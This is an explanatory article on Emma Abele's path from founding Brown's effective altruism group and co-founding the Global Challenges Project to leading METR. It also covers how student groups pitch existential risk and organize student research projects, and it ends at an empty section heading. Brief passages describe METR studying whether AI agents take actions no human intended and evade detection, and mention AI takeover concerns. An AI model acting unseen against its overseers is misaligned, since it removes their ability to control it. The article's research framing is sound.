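# Emma Abele on building university communities around AI safety and existential risk

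## Emma Abele's career and the student groups it began in

Emma Abele started the effective altruism group at Brown University and helped found the Global Challenges Project (GCP), which supported the students who run such groups. She later became executive director of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI systems. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its university groups are one route into AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious or catastrophic harm, and Abele entered the field that way.

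It is hard to measure how many people take this route. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of the movement, used a survey to compare possible influences on people. EA groups ranked between second and fourth on several measures, ahead of many EA organizations and popular pieces of writing. On one measure, university groups accounted for 65 to 75 percent of the groups' impact. The funder published these figures in a call for outreach proposals, as a reason to fund more work with students. They should be read with caution, because they reflect what people credited afterwards and don't show how many would have found the same work without a group. Students who look for an EA club in the first week of term were probably already leaning toward that work.

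Individual careers at least show that the path exists. The Harvard Crimson's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* introduced Nikola Jurkovic in 2023 as president of Harvard's undergraduate group, and METR later hired Jurkovic straight out of college. Jemima Jones ran the group at Durham University, interned at GCP, and then joined the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports groups around the world, to help run its mentorship program for university organizers. So some alumni of student groups go on to support other student groups, which matters when counting alumni.

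### Effective altruism and existential risk

*How best to do good*, an article in Williams College's student newspaper, The Williams Record, gives a fair picture of how students first meet these ideas. Students in a weekly discussion group consider an argument about nuclear war. Suppose one war kills 99 percent of humanity and another kills everyone. The difference in deaths is one percent of the population, but the argument is that the second war is far worse than that difference suggests, because it also prevents all the good lives people might have led afterwards.

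This assumes that people who will exist only if humanity survives already matter. Not everyone agrees. Someone who thinks that failing to create a happy person harms nobody will still consider extinction terrible, but mainly for the people who die.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects; a permanent global tyranny might qualify. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. One can worry about existential risks without being a longtermist, though people often conflate the two because longtermists tend to worry about these risks. If a catastrophe is likely enough within a few decades, concern for people already alive is reason enough to work on preventing it. Abele has written that she prioritizes AI risk regardless of her views on longtermism.

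Cause prioritization means deciding which problems deserve the most effort by comparing how much good work on each would do. A student choosing a career might compare malaria, factory farming, engineered pandemics and AI. The usual method is to ask how large each problem is, how many people already work on it, and how far one more person's effort would go. Some of the answers depend on values, such as how much a chicken's suffering counts compared with a child's. Others depend on facts, or guesses at facts, such as how soon very capable AI will arrive. Two people with the same values can therefore choose different fields because they disagree about the facts.

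According to 34th Street, a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania, the movement now devotes a plurality of its efforts to preventing human extinction by AI, where global health and poverty once came first. Whether "plurality" is right presumably depends on whether one counts money, careers or conversation, but there is little doubt that the movement has shifted toward AI. Organizers therefore have to decide how early to bring up AI with a student who came to hear about effective charities.

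### What a student group does in a year

A group organizer is the person, usually a student, who runs a university group. The group's main activity each year is commonly an introductory fellowship, several weeks of readings and discussions that introduce students to effective altruism. Despite the name, fellows are unpaid, and the course is closer to an informal seminar than to an academic post. Students apply near the start of a term, the organizer sorts them into small groups, and a facilitator, often a student who took the course earlier, leads the discussion. At Williams the group also offered an in-depth fellowship for those who wanted to continue.

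Alongside the course, organizers meet one-to-one with each student for perhaps an hour to discuss which problems the student cares about and what jobs or internships might follow. A general interest can turn into a plan in these conversations. This is also when an organizer has the most influence over a student, who may be only eighteen.

Otherwise, the groups run events. UChicago EA's *Effective Altruism at UChicago* advertises reading and discussion meetups, skill-building workshops, socials and career coaching. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Groups Resource Centre 2025* (2025), a library of guidance for organizers, covers similar topics, along with retreats, funding and members' wellbeing.

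Running a student group is a lot of work for a volunteer with coursework, and because organizers graduate, a group can lose most of what it has learned every two or three years. One answer is outside support, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Organizer Support Program (OSP)*, through which a new organizer can get a ready-made plan for the first semester and a workshop on running a first introductory fellowship. GCP was an earlier attempt to solve the same problem, in 2021.

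Students interested in AI no longer need to come through an EA group. *AI Safety University Organizing*, a guide collecting the opinions of organizers from 13 AI safety groups on 27 strategy questions, describes rapid growth in the number of such groups worldwide. Its contributors call their views rough early guesses. When Abele was organizing at Brown, her group covered AI alongside global poverty and animal welfare, so students who cared about only one of these causes still encountered the others.

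### From Brown to the Global Challenges Project

The main source for Abele's early career is the short bio on her profile at the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. In it she lists starting the Brown group, working on EA Virtual Programs, doing some cultivated-meat research and volunteering at ALLFED. She gives no dates, and the list may not be chronological.

The Brown group was running by early 2021. That spring, Brown Effective Altruism offered a program of student projects with participants from ten universities, including Harvard, Stanford and MIT. The group continued after its founder was no longer involved, and an organizer who posts on the forum as taoburga was running it a year or two later.

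The Centre for Effective Altruism runs EA Virtual Programs, which offers courses like the introductory fellowship online for people with no group nearby. Work there would have shown Abele the same course from the provider's side, as one to deliver at scale to strangers.

The two remaining items concern cultivated meat and ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. Cultivated meat is grown from animal cells, and its supporters hope it will replace factory farming. ALLFED studies how to feed people after a catastrophe that destroys harvests, such as a nuclear winter. In one forum comment, Abele asks how plant-based and cell-based products might both fail to replace farmed ones. In another, she asks to hear more about reducing existential risk for a civilization that has already been through a disaster. She had spent time on at least two other problems before AI became her priority,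 and she has written that ending factory farming once ranked first for her.

Abele then started GCP with others. Her bio describes it as "a new meta EA org", where "meta" means that the organization supports the movement rather than working directly on the world's problems. *May 2021* (2021), a report from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for this sort of supporting work, records grants to Abele, James Aung, Bella Forristal and Henry Sleight to find new ways of supporting university groups. *Meet the team*, a staff page at 80,000 Hours, the careers charity where Forristal now works, also lists her as part of the "co-founding team".

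It is unclear when Abele left GCP, but she had a new job by March 2023. GCP continued without her, and whoever ran its later workshops is responsible for them. It was still receiving money for student workshops on AI safety and biosecurity in November 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Challenges Project General Support November 2024* (2024).

### METR

In March 2023 Abele became chief of staff of a small project that tested what AI models could do. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and with DeepMind's chief scientist, led the project within the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's research organization. According to an older version of her METR staff biography, *Emma Abele*, she grew and managed the team and helped Barnes set its direction. The biography lists her background as fluid mechanics and "education of large-scale societal challenges". The second phrase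 presumably refers to GCP and her student organizing, worded for readers unfamiliar with effective altruism.

The project then became its own organization. According to *Updates*, METR's list of announcements, the project announced on September 19, 2023 that it would leave ARC, and it took the name METR on December 4. The list dates Abele's move from president to executive director to April 26, 2024, when Barnes became head of research. In October 2024, with Abele in charge, METR announced support from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR calls this its first institutional-scale funding.

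METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It measures what agents can do on a computer, up to carrying out AI research by themselves, and more recently has also studied whether they might take actions that no human intended and whether anyone would catch them. It works with the large AI companies on some of these assessments but accepts no funding from them, apart from free use of their models.

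Abele ran METR for less than a year. She has been on leave since February 2025, according to the current version of METR's *Emma Abele*. In June 2026, it still listed her as an adviser and board member. METR's announcements through November 2026 don't mention a return. Barnes is now chief executive, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*, and Chris Painter was president by September 2026.

Abele arrived at METR with both a technical background and experience running groups, and METR has never explained which of the two got her the job. One career like hers doesn't prove that student organizing works, even though METR later became prominent. But the duties METR describes, recruiting people and managing a young team, resemble an organizer's more than a researcher's.

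### What Abele has written

Abele spent years working on student groups but has published very little about them under her own name. Her signed writing on the EA Forum consists of one question post and 22 comments. No other signed post, talk or interview on student organizing appears to be public.

Several of the comments are thanks or short questions. In one, Abele asks a member of an EA group at Microsoft how much its members discuss AI safety, after noticing Bill Gates's recommendation on the cover of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. Two comments are more substantial, though still brief remarks in other people's discussions. In one, Abele reports which kinds of outreach Brown students responded well to, and in the other, Abele objects to sorting problems into "longtermist" and "neartermist".

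In the question post *What are some EA projects for students to do*, Abele asks for projects that undergraduates could take on after an introductory fellowship. She writes on behalf of "some other EA community builders and I", so this plan too is a joint one. The post probably dates from around the start of 2021, because the program it announces closely resembles the one that Brown's group offered that spring. The bio must come from roughly the same year, since GCP was still being set up. These pieces come from near the beginning of her career as an organizer, and she may well have changed her mind since.

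The longer documents are harder to attribute. Brown's page for the projects program is unsigned. The Global Challenges Project's *Guide to running a retreat/summit* (2022), a step-by-step manual from choosing a date to writing to the guests, credits only the organization. GCP's advice also spread through other people's documents, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Some advice the CEA groups team gives to new university group organizers* (July 2022), which took much of its wording from a GCP presentation, again without a named author. Abele may have written much of this material or hardly any of it.

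## Choosing what to tell students first

On June 6, 2021, Abele wrote on the EA Forum that she had talked about effective altruism with many Brown students, most of them very progressive. She had noticed that outreach at Brown worked better when it led with careers or the long-term future than when it was "GiveWell style". GiveWell is a charity evaluator that looks for the organizations, mostly working in poor countries, that save or improve the most lives per dollar. Groups commonly opened their outreach with charities like these.

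### The trouble with the charity pitch

Abele joined a discussion that Cullen O'Keefe (2021) had started three months earlier with *What Makes Outreach to Progressives Hard*. O'Keefe had led the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School and had largely failed to get progressive students to promise even very modest donations to GiveWell charities. In the post, he lists the objections he thinks are most common, but he doesn't claim they are the best ones.

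Many progressives know private foreign aid through stories of patronizing donors. They conclude that the relationship between rich donors and poor recipients is itself the problem, and that choosing charities more carefully won't fix it. They distrust cost-benefit analysis because they associate economics with excuses for inequality at home. They also tend to think that large problems require restructuring society, which seems not to interest a movement that talks mostly about charities. O'Keefe adds that some object to ranking problems at all, since they see different kinds of oppression as connected.

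Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that most of these objections were aimed at the charity pitch. He guessed a pitch starting with the long-term future might do better with this audience. A speaker could begin with climate change, then point out that future generations have no political representation on any issue. Longtermists also tend to favor policy change, even when its effects are hard to measure, which should appeal to people who want systemic change.

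Others in the thread doubted this. Stefan Schubert thought some people would see the far future as a "luxury problem" that only the privileged have time for, and would be less likely to see global poverty that way. Another commenter, JoshYou, pointed out that people link worries about AI with Elon Musk and Silicon Valley libertarians, whom many progressives dislike.

Abele's comment supports Todd, and she suggests that the charity pitch seemed to do worse because it provoked the objections O'Keefe had listed. But this is one organizer's impression, without numbers or a comparison group, and it's unclear whether "better" meant more sign-ups, more students finishing the course or just fewer arguments. Abele also reports on careers and the long-term future together, so the focus on careers alone could explain the difference. Students have little money and a career to choose, which gives them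 a reason to prefer a talk about careers whatever they think of the far future.

To compare pitches fairly, an organizer could split a campus mailing list at random and advertise the same talk, by the same speaker, with a different opening for each part, about charities, careers or the long-term future. The organizer would then record who comes, who is still attending six weeks later and what they are doing after a year. But if 10 percent of students respond to one pitch and 15 percent to another, it takes roughly 700 students per pitch to detect the difference reliably. One club can't get a sample that large for much beyond email opens. Twenty clubs could do it together, but no such comparison appears to be public.

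People still raise the objection about privilege. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* quotes a former participant in a summer program that taught teenagers about AI risk and was funded by donors from the movement. She thinks AI frightens very rich white men because "it's the only thing they have to fear". Brian Berkey, a University of Pennsylvania professor who has long given to the global poor, wants a broad progressive movement and has a related worry that AI will attract only a narrow group of people. Todd's pitch may have replaced one set of objections with another, though Abele doesn't say how often she heard these.

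### Abele's case against sorting causes by philosophy

About a year later, Abele objected to sorting causes into "longtermist" and "neartermist" at all. She was commenting on *EA is more than longtermism*, a forum post of May 3, 2022, which used grant figures to show that the movement still funded plenty of work outside longtermism.

The argument is roughly that a person's philosophy doesn't more or less settle which cause they put first. People picture cause prioritization as a flowchart in which longtermists work on AI safety, or perhaps on another existential risk, and everyone else chooses between global health and factory farming according to how much they think animals matter. But Abele had held three positions that the flowchart doesn't allow. She once put factory farming first for longtermist reasons, and at another time put biological risk first for neartermist reasons. By the time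 of the comment, she put AI first whatever she thought about longtermism.

Abele also argues more broadly that most people in the movement, herself included, overrate philosophical questions and underrate factual ones. Her examples of factual questions are how soon powerful AI will arrive, how much effort it would take to make biological weapons obsolete, and which diseases cause the most intense suffering.

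The examples show that the flowchart fails as a strict rule. They give less support to the broader claim, because Abele doesn't say what changed her mind each time. It may have been new facts, but she could also have revised her views on animals or just met different people. The flowchart could also still be right most of the time as a rule of thumb.

Other people have reached similar conclusions. A forum author who posts as Lizka distinguishes work done for the sake of the long-term future from work on causes that people call longtermist. A biosecurity researcher, for example, may just want to stop the next pandemic. One reader who worked on pandemic preparedness thanked Lizka because they had felt uncomfortable about not having a settled view on longtermism. Lizka also quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, who gives the strong philosophical version of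 longtermism only a minority of his moral weight. He works on AI because he thinks the risks are close and serious enough to justify the work without that philosophy.

### When philosophy still changes the ranking

Some made-up numbers show where Abele's claim holds. Suppose a good health charity saves a life for $5,000, so $1 billion would save 200,000 lives. If only the eight billion people alive today count, spending that $1 billion on AI safety saves more lives on average when it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 40,000. If future people count too, and there will be a hundred times as many of them, the threshold falls to about 1 in 4 million.

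Someone who thinks the money buys a reduction of 1 in 10,000 should choose AI whether or not they accept longtermism, and someone who thinks it buys 1 in a billion should choose the charity. Longtermism changes the choice only for estimates in between. When Abele says that AI comes first regardless, she implies that her estimate is above the higher threshold, though she gives no figures. The range in between widens as one counts more future people, and some longtermists count so many that almost no estimate is too small for them to choose AI.

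Longtermism also matters more for some risks than for others. A danger that will arrive in 200 years is no threat to anyone alive now, and a dictatorship that kills few people may be a disaster mainly because of how long it lasts. This affects priorities even within AI, so two students could agree that AI comes first and still want to work on quite different problems. The forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* describes a shift among longtermists from AI takeover toward the danger that a few humans will use AI to seize extreme power.

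Animals are the other obvious case, since no forecast about AI can settle how much a chicken's suffering counts.

There is also some evidence that organizers who convince students the risk of extinction is high won't necessarily persuade them to act. In an online survey, 938 New York University students read a short introduction to existential risk, which included an estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of extinction this century. About half then put the chance at 10 percent or more, but 48 percent of those students still didn't consider reducing the risk a global priority. Maybe they doubted that anyone could do much about it, or were only repeating a number they had just read.

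For a first conversation, though, Abele's advice seems sound. Scott Alexander argues in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* that talking about existential risk directs objections to the question that matters most, whether there is a high chance that we'll all die soon. If the topic is longtermism, people are drawn into arguing about whether anyone can predict how their actions will affect the year 30,000.

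This doesn't quite fit Abele's earlier comment that "longtermist-first" outreach was what worked. She may have changed her mind, or the outreach that worked at Brown may have been about AI and pandemics, under a label she later came to dislike. An organizer who takes both comments seriously would probably start with the student's career, bring up AI as a danger within the student's own lifetime, and leave longtermism for later. Abele never recommends this combination herself; it is inferred from her two comments.

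### A general group or an AI safety group

If AI is the top priority regardless of philosophy, an organizer might reasonably skip effective altruism and start an AI safety group. Abele's comments don't address this choice, though her conclusion about AI supports starting an AI group. But she had at least two other top priorities before AI, and a group devoted to either would have had little reason to help her switch causes, which supports starting a general group.

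The first argument for an AI safety group is that it is honest, because students who join know what the organizers think is important. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (2026), a former Centre for Effective Altruism employee who posts as hbesceli says that anyone who wants to move people into AI safety should do outreach for AI safety directly. An AI group can also reach computer science students who dislike effective altruism or have no interest in comparing charities. It can cover AI safety in more depth, since it doesn't have to spend half its course on topics like malaria and chicken welfare.

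A general group is better for students who don't yet know what they want to work on, and for organizers who aren't sure they have picked the right problem. It's easier to ask whether AI safety deserves so many people when some members work on something else. Students can also change fields without leaving their friends. This matters more if Abele is right about facts, since facts and forecasts change faster than most people's moral views. But every member has to hear about several problems they won't work on, and the group inherits whatever reputation effective altruism has on campus.

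In *AI Safety University Organizing*, organizers of 13 AI safety groups were unsure whether an AI group should actively distance itself from EA groups. Some worried that EA would put off students curious about AI, while others valued the shared motivation and shared organizers. At a workshop, about 15 organizers voted on specific claims. They voted 9 to 3.5 against the claim that it was fine to hold socials or coworking sessions jointly with the EA club (half votes were apparently allowed), and 8 to 0.5 in favor of working with AI ethics clubs.

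They also voted 9 to 0.5 that advertising should mention catastrophic risks explicitly, but 8 to 3.5 against being as truthful as possible in outreach if that included sounding gloomy. So an AI group faces a version of Abele's problem, because even if it advertises the danger, it still has to decide how frightened to sound. An organizer at the University of Buenos Aires described a softer approach, in which the course materials introduced catastrophic risks gradually. One regular participant, a physics professor, had come to learn about reducing bias in her research and discovered that the field was much bigger than she expected. The approach seems to have gone well in her case, but other people might feel misled.

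These views come from people who had already chosen to run AI groups, so they can't settle whether that was the right choice. No one compared what members of the two kinds of group went on to do. The organizers counted about 70 AI safety groups, many of which had split off from EA groups, but that count doesn't show how many students joined. There seem to be no public figures for 2025 or 2026 comparing membership of the two kinds of group.

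In a recent example at Penn, every former organizer of the EA group had graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety" by 2024, according to 34th Street Magazine. Hazem Hassan, who revived the group, opened its first general meeting with a charity comparison: the cost of training one guide dog could pay for about 2,000 operations to prevent blindness. Hassan was considering a move into AI safety, partly because of a paper in which even skeptical forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 7.6 percent. A factual estimate had helped persuade him, much as Abele would predict, but he still introduced the group with charity.

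An organizer who can't decide might imagine a student who finishes the course, thinks hard and chooses to work on farm animals. A general group makes sense if that would feel like a success, but if it would feel like a failure, it's fairer to put AI in the name. A campus with enough volunteers can have both groups, but if one exhausted organizer runs both, they will probably both be bad.

### The complaint that groups steer newcomers

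The worst option is a general group that has privately decided where everyone should end up. Hawking (2022), in *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, accused student groups of this. A friend of Hawking's went to the first session of an introductory fellowship, where the organizers laid out the basic arguments and invited criticism. When he criticized the arguments, the organizers thanked him, gave no satisfying answer and spent the rest of the course building on the claims he had rejected. Other organizers read introductions from a script, or recorded details of private conversations in a database without asking. One organizer admitted that if a series of moves could turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play those moves.

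Hawking thinks this happens because groups are judged by whether they produce highly engaged members, so organizers spend their time on students who agree quickly. Students who challenge the arguments take longer and may never join. But the movement says it needs people who can work out which problems matter most, and those people are presumably more likely than most to challenge the arguments.

An organizer who had worked in Cambridge since 2015 agreed with much of this. At one freshers' fair, the organizer's team overheard about ten groups of three calling EA a cult after visiting its table. Two or three thousand people had passed through, so that was only about 1 percent, though most people don't say such things within earshot. Another commenter thought it would be silly to give up useful methods because of a few sarcastic teenagers, and wanted to hear from capable people who shared the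 movement's goals and had thought carefully before deciding not to join. The same commenter pointed out that Hawking's two imagined students, a skeptic who leaves and an aimless one who stays, were speculation, and that one could just as easily imagine a skeptic who stays.

That is a fair criticism of the evidence, most of which comes from Hawking's friends. The movement's own survey doesn't resolve it. Among highly engaged respondents, 47 percent gave top priority only to a longtermist cause and 13 percent to a neartermist one, while among the less engaged the figures were 26 and 31 percent. The survey would show this difference whether people change their minds as they learn more or those who disagree drift away.

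The evidence about incentives is better. From 2018 to 2021, hbesceli managed the Centre for Effective Altruism's grants to community builders, and judged groups mainly by examples of members who had taken potentially high-impact jobs. Organizers were therefore giving students career advice while their own funding depended partly on what those students chose. hbesceli now considers this a mistake, although it's hard to tell how much it changed what organizers did. Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the University of Toronto's group, told 34th Street Magazine that her mentors at the Centre were "proselytize-y", and she quit because she disliked feeling "instrumental".

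An AI safety group is open about its conclusion, but its members can still make friendship depend on agreement. Hawking warns that if students get respect and a social circle only for saying that AI safety is a big deal, some will say it for that reason. One of Hawking's remedies is to offer pizza to people who dropped out of the course in exchange for hearing why. At the first session, an organizer who agrees with Abele could also say which problem they put first, name the two or three factual estimates behind that ranking, and ask the students which one looks wrong. If a student has a good objection, the group should return to it the following week, before relying on the disputed estimate.

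## Giving students projects after an introductory course

Students who finish an introductory fellowship have spent weeks reading about urgent problems, but often have no obvious way to work on them. At Brown, the usual next step was an in-depth fellowship, which Brown Effective Altruism described as covering many of the same topics at greater length, with more attention to careers. But by then some students would rather work on something than keep reading.

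Organizers elsewhere had the same problem. In *What comes after the intro fellowship?*, Agarwalla (2022) reports having the same conversation with several of them at a conference in Boston. Their students wanted projects and internships branded as part of the movement, and there were too few. Agarwalla thought groups could create more term-time activities, but that adding internships would eventually require more mentors than the movement had.

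### Abele's three criteria

Abele had raised the problem about eighteen months earlier, in her forum question about student projects. She posted it no later than November 17, 2020, the date of a comment that links to *A collection of researchy projects for Aspiring EAs*, a list for members of the movement's group in Israel.

Abele and her fellow organizers wanted projects that undergraduates could finish in a few months at about five hours a week, alone or in a group. Each project should build career capital (skills, contacts and credentials that make a person more useful in later jobs) or let students test their fit for a common career in the movement. It should also carry little risk of accidental harm. She gives no reasons for these criteria.

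A student with a full course load can keep up about five hours of work a week, and a project of a few months fits inside a semester. Students would probably drop a longer one during exams.

The career criterion makes sense because beginners rarely produce research that anyone needs. The Israeli list's author had hoped that part-time volunteers without expertise could speed up research, but thought this unlikely after many conversations. Advancing one institute's research agenda in economics and philosophy seemed to require the equivalent of a PhD, and newcomers could mostly explain papers or review the literature. A member of the Israeli research group replied that personal fit and career capital were the main reasons to take part. If that is right, a project that ends in a dull report can still be worth doing, because the student finds out whether research suits them.

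Because a student project has so little direct benefit, even a small chance of serious harm can make it not worth doing. A student who sends officials a badly prepared proposal may make them less willing to read the next one, and a biology student could publish something dangerous without realizing it.

### What people suggested

A commenter named Brian asked whether Abele had considered sending students to volunteer roles or internships instead. Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people found new charities, took interns for as little as five hours a week. The advantage of an internship is that an organization wants the work and someone there will notice if it's bad. Abele replied that the organizers already steered some students toward such roles but still saw room for a projects program.

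Brian also suggested starting a related student group, such as a chapter of One for the World, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, or a group promoting alternatives to meat. Brian admitted that starting a group on meat alternatives would take longer and probably need more than five hours a week. Abele liked the idea even though it didn't fit her time limit well. Brown already had a One for the World chapter, and she was getting some students to start an alternative protein group.

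Another commenter recommended doing unsolicited work for charities, such as market research or graphic design, and emailing it to them. This had led the commenter to some good opportunities, though charities hadn't always welcomed the work. The commenter thought saying no was no burden to them. That seems too optimistic, since someone has to read the work first, and a charity that gets ten such emails a week will stop reading them.

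The suggestion that fits best came from a commenter who had spent spare time estimating the cost-effectiveness of many interventions. The commenter doubted that the estimates had improved the world at all, but found them a huge help in applying to GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, and got fairly far in the process without receiving an offer. Abele agreed and said she was adding the idea to the list of project types for students.

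A student who worked five hours a week for 12 weeks would have 60 hours. The commenter had spent a few hours a day, most days, for up to a week on each estimate, or very roughly 15 hours. At that rate, the student could finish about four estimates in a semester.

For example, a student might estimate the cost per year of use when a charity spends $200,000 giving reading glasses to 20,000 people (the numbers are invented). If half of them wear the glasses for two years, that is 20,000 years of use at $10 each. If only a tenth do, each year costs $50. The student learns that the cost depends mostly on how many people keep wearing the glasses, and can spend the remaining hours looking for studies of that.

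Four such estimates fit the time limit, and they test whether a student enjoys this kind of work, which many people don't. They also give the student something to show an employer, although the only evidence that employers care comes from one applicant, who didn't get the job. The risk of harm is low if the spreadsheet remains an exercise, and higher if the student starts advising donors. A student working alone can also make the same mistake in all four estimates, which is a bigger weakness. Three estimates, with the last 15 hours kept for criticism and corrections, would probably teach more.

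### Student-led High Impact Projects

In spring 2021 Brown's group offered Student-led High Impact Projects (SHIPs), which drew students from ten universities. This was almost certainly the program Abele had announced in the question, though nobody seems to have confirmed that publicly. Like SHIPs, the announced program was for students who had completed an introductory fellowship, and it aimed to give them experience and test their fit for a career. SHIPs also began within months of the question.

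Students could join to do a project alone, work in a group or run a reading group. According to Brown Effective Altruism, the program began with an optional month for students to work out which project would be most useful to them. Those who had already had career mentoring or had a good idea could skip it. Most of the suggested projects involved research, from literature reviews to developing hardware. The group's list also included forecasting, surveys and interviews, workshops, and evaluating other people's research.

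It's less clear what support students got after the first month. A facilitator called Lenny advertised a projects program in nearly the same words, with weekly meetings to check progress, feedback from experienced members of the movement and a showcase at the end. SHIPs may have worked similarly.

One participant later posted three ideas from the program on the forum, saying that they seemed worth pursuing but that the participant lacked the background to do so well. One was to lobby influential people to make the altruistic choice the default, for example in organ donation or catering. Another was to persuade celebrities to give to effective charities. The third was to study what would happen if the US government moved its farm subsidies from conventional meat to alternative proteins.

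A commenter pointed out that entirely different parts of government would handle the various defaults, so they had little in common in practice. The lobbying and celebrity ideas also depend on contacts, which a student can't acquire in 60 hours, and a clumsy attempt could do some harm. The subsidy idea is more promising, because a student could start with a literature review. Someone who knew agricultural policy could have narrowed it to a manageable question in perhaps half an hour.

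No evaluation of SHIPs appears to be public, so it's unknown how many students finished a project or whether it changed what they did next. Abele promised one commenter on her question an update on how the program turned out, but if she gave one, it isn't public.

In a 2022 reply to Agarwalla, Per Ivar Friborg, who was involved with the group at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), proposed a shared library of student projects sorted by track record, including a category for projects that had gone badly. Several organizers at a GCP summit had wanted one. A library would save groups from devising every project themselves, but students also need a reason to start. The Israeli list included concrete research projects, but reportedly nobody had got in touch to take one on.

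### Putting the project inside the course

Some groups start projects during the course. *Running a Project-Based Intro Fellowship* describes how the group at Northeastern University's London campus added project sections to its weekly workbook, so that students would have most of a project by the end. The organizers replaced the last two weeks of the course with a week for finishing projects and a poster session. They hoped busy students would be more likely to stay once they had started their own projects.

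Fewer students dropped out than the year before, and about 60 people came to the final event, up from fewer than 20. But the organizers had made the event compulsory for fellows, and the 60 included friends and professionals from outside. They had also redesigned their advertising, enlarged the discussion groups and made a point of befriending every fellow. The organizer who wrote the account wasn't sure the project caused the improvement, and any of these other changes could have caused it. The friendships seem at least as likely an explanation as the project.

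At NTNU, members worked on practical projects every week, but some who had been active for more than a year were getting less and less out of them. According to *From Practical Projects to Self Development*, the group added projects designed mainly for learning, which likely made members more engaged.

### Mentored research

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) pairs students and other newcomers with researchers who propose the projects. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Students at Berkeley organized the program in spring 2023, borrowing its name and much of its design from a Stanford group. SPAR (2023) explains that other university groups had tried research programs but run short of mentors and organizers' time, and that pooling the work across universities might solve both problems.

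Twelve researchers offered projects that spring and chose 38 participants from 96 applicants. Most of the researchers wanted people with strong machine learning experience. Students who hadn't studied AI safety had to take a course alongside the research. The Berkeley organizers spent little time on the projects once they were under way, which kept the program easy to run but made it harder to notice when a project was going wrong.

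SPAR has since grown much larger. The spring 2025 round had more than 160 participants (SPAR, 2025), and by that autumn there were 309 in 55 countries, according to Kairos, which now runs the program. *SPAR Spring 2026* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) advertised more than 130 projects for the next round, which lasted three months and typically took 5 to 20 hours a week, so the lightest were close to Abele's limit. For a later round in 2026, Kairos received 6,000 applications and expected to accept well over 500 people (Kairos, 2026). If each application came from a different person, about 9 percent would get in, compared with 40 percent in 2023.

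Some SPAR projects have led to papers at major machine learning conferences and to job offers. Kairos found about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after one of its programs. An AI agent searched for former participants' current jobs, and staff checked each match. The figure covers all of Kairos's programs, so SPAR's share is unknown. Kairos credits its programs with a large fraction of these careers, partly because many of the people hadn't dealt with any other organization in the field. This is some evidence that the programs made a difference, though the same doubt applies as with student groups.

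Abele's criteria cover the project but not the career it leads to, so they don't address the harm a student might later do. A commenter on Kairos's announcement asked how Kairos would keep the people it trained from helping AI companies move faster. An organizer of a university AI safety group replied that far fewer people work on safety than on making AI more capable, so accidentally training one capabilities researcher for each safety researcher would probably still be worth it. The commenter wasn't satisfied, and wanted a robust program to encourage people to leave jobs in which they thought they were making things worse.

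The Cambridge High Impact Research Project (CHIRP) is smaller and covers more problems. Its first round ran from January to March 2026, with projects on existential risk, biosecurity, global health and animal welfare. Small teams met a mentor every week and wrote a 3,000-word report, and the best team won £1,000. CHIRP welcomed any Cambridge student, including people who had never heard of effective altruism, for whom the project replaced an introductory course.

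CHIRP's *Mentee handbook* says the aim is "not to produce groundbreaking research, it's to produce groundbreaking researchers". Mentors could criticize a draft but not write any of it. Each team also had a research manager, who checked on progress, dealt with quarrels and, about two weeks in, asked whether the project was worth continuing. Asking this was a sensible response to the trouble at Berkeley, though the organizers didn't expect to stop any project early.

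No results from CHIRP appear to be public. Its website says past participants felt more able to get full-time jobs, but this was CHIRP's first round, so the claim presumably refers to the similar Oxford and London programs it copied.

### What mentors and selection add

The SHIPs participant lacked the background to turn an idea into a question that a student could answer, and a mentor can supply it. But mentoring takes a lot of time. A CHIRP mentor gave about two hours a week for eight weeks, or 16 hours. Three students working six hours a week would put in 144 hours over the same period, so each hour from the mentor would support nine from students. The mentor would have got more done alone unless an hour of a beginner's work is worth more than a ninth of an hour of the mentor's. The case for mentoring therefore rests mostly on what the students do later, which is what CHIRP's organizers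 say they care about.

Six years after Abele's question, the problem was evidently still there. The Catalyst Program, which planned its first student projects for September 28 to December 7, 2026, was especially keen on undergraduates who had just finished an introductory course and were "now looking for something to do". One way to get more mentors is to accept less experienced ones. In *Catalyst Program mentor applications now open!*, Foerster, Hoffman and Habich (2026) invited graduate students and even highly experienced undergraduates to mentor, and admitted that such a program relies partly on the goodwill of more senior people. Less experienced mentors may need help themselves, and Kairos is hiring research managers to support the newer mentors at SPAR.

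Selection makes mentors easier to recruit, because they can turn away anyone they don't want. SPAR promises mentors that they can choose their mentees and don't have to take any. Selection also makes the results look better than they are, since mentors pick people who were likely to do well anyway. SPAR doesn't require research experience, and many successful mentees have had none, but it tells applicants that experience always helps. A first-year student who has just finished an introductory fellowship will often lose out to someone who has already trained a neural network.

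With so many applicants, SPAR could measure how much the program itself adds. Mentors could choose their clear favorites as usual, then fill the last 100 places by lottery from 200 applicants they considered equally good. If 20 of the 100 admitted by lottery and 15 of the 100 rejected were working in AI safety two years later, a count of successful alumni would greatly overstate the program's effect. With groups that small, even the gap of five could be due to chance. Combining the results of several rounds would give a clearer answer.

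Most applicants would still be turned down, and Agarwalla suspected that ready-made opportunities weren't good for most students anyway, because the movement needs people who start things themselves. A group can avoid rejecting anyone by letting students choose their own question and having an older member read a draft every two weeks, which takes the older member perhaps an hour each time.

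## Running workshops and supporting organizers through the Global Challenges Project

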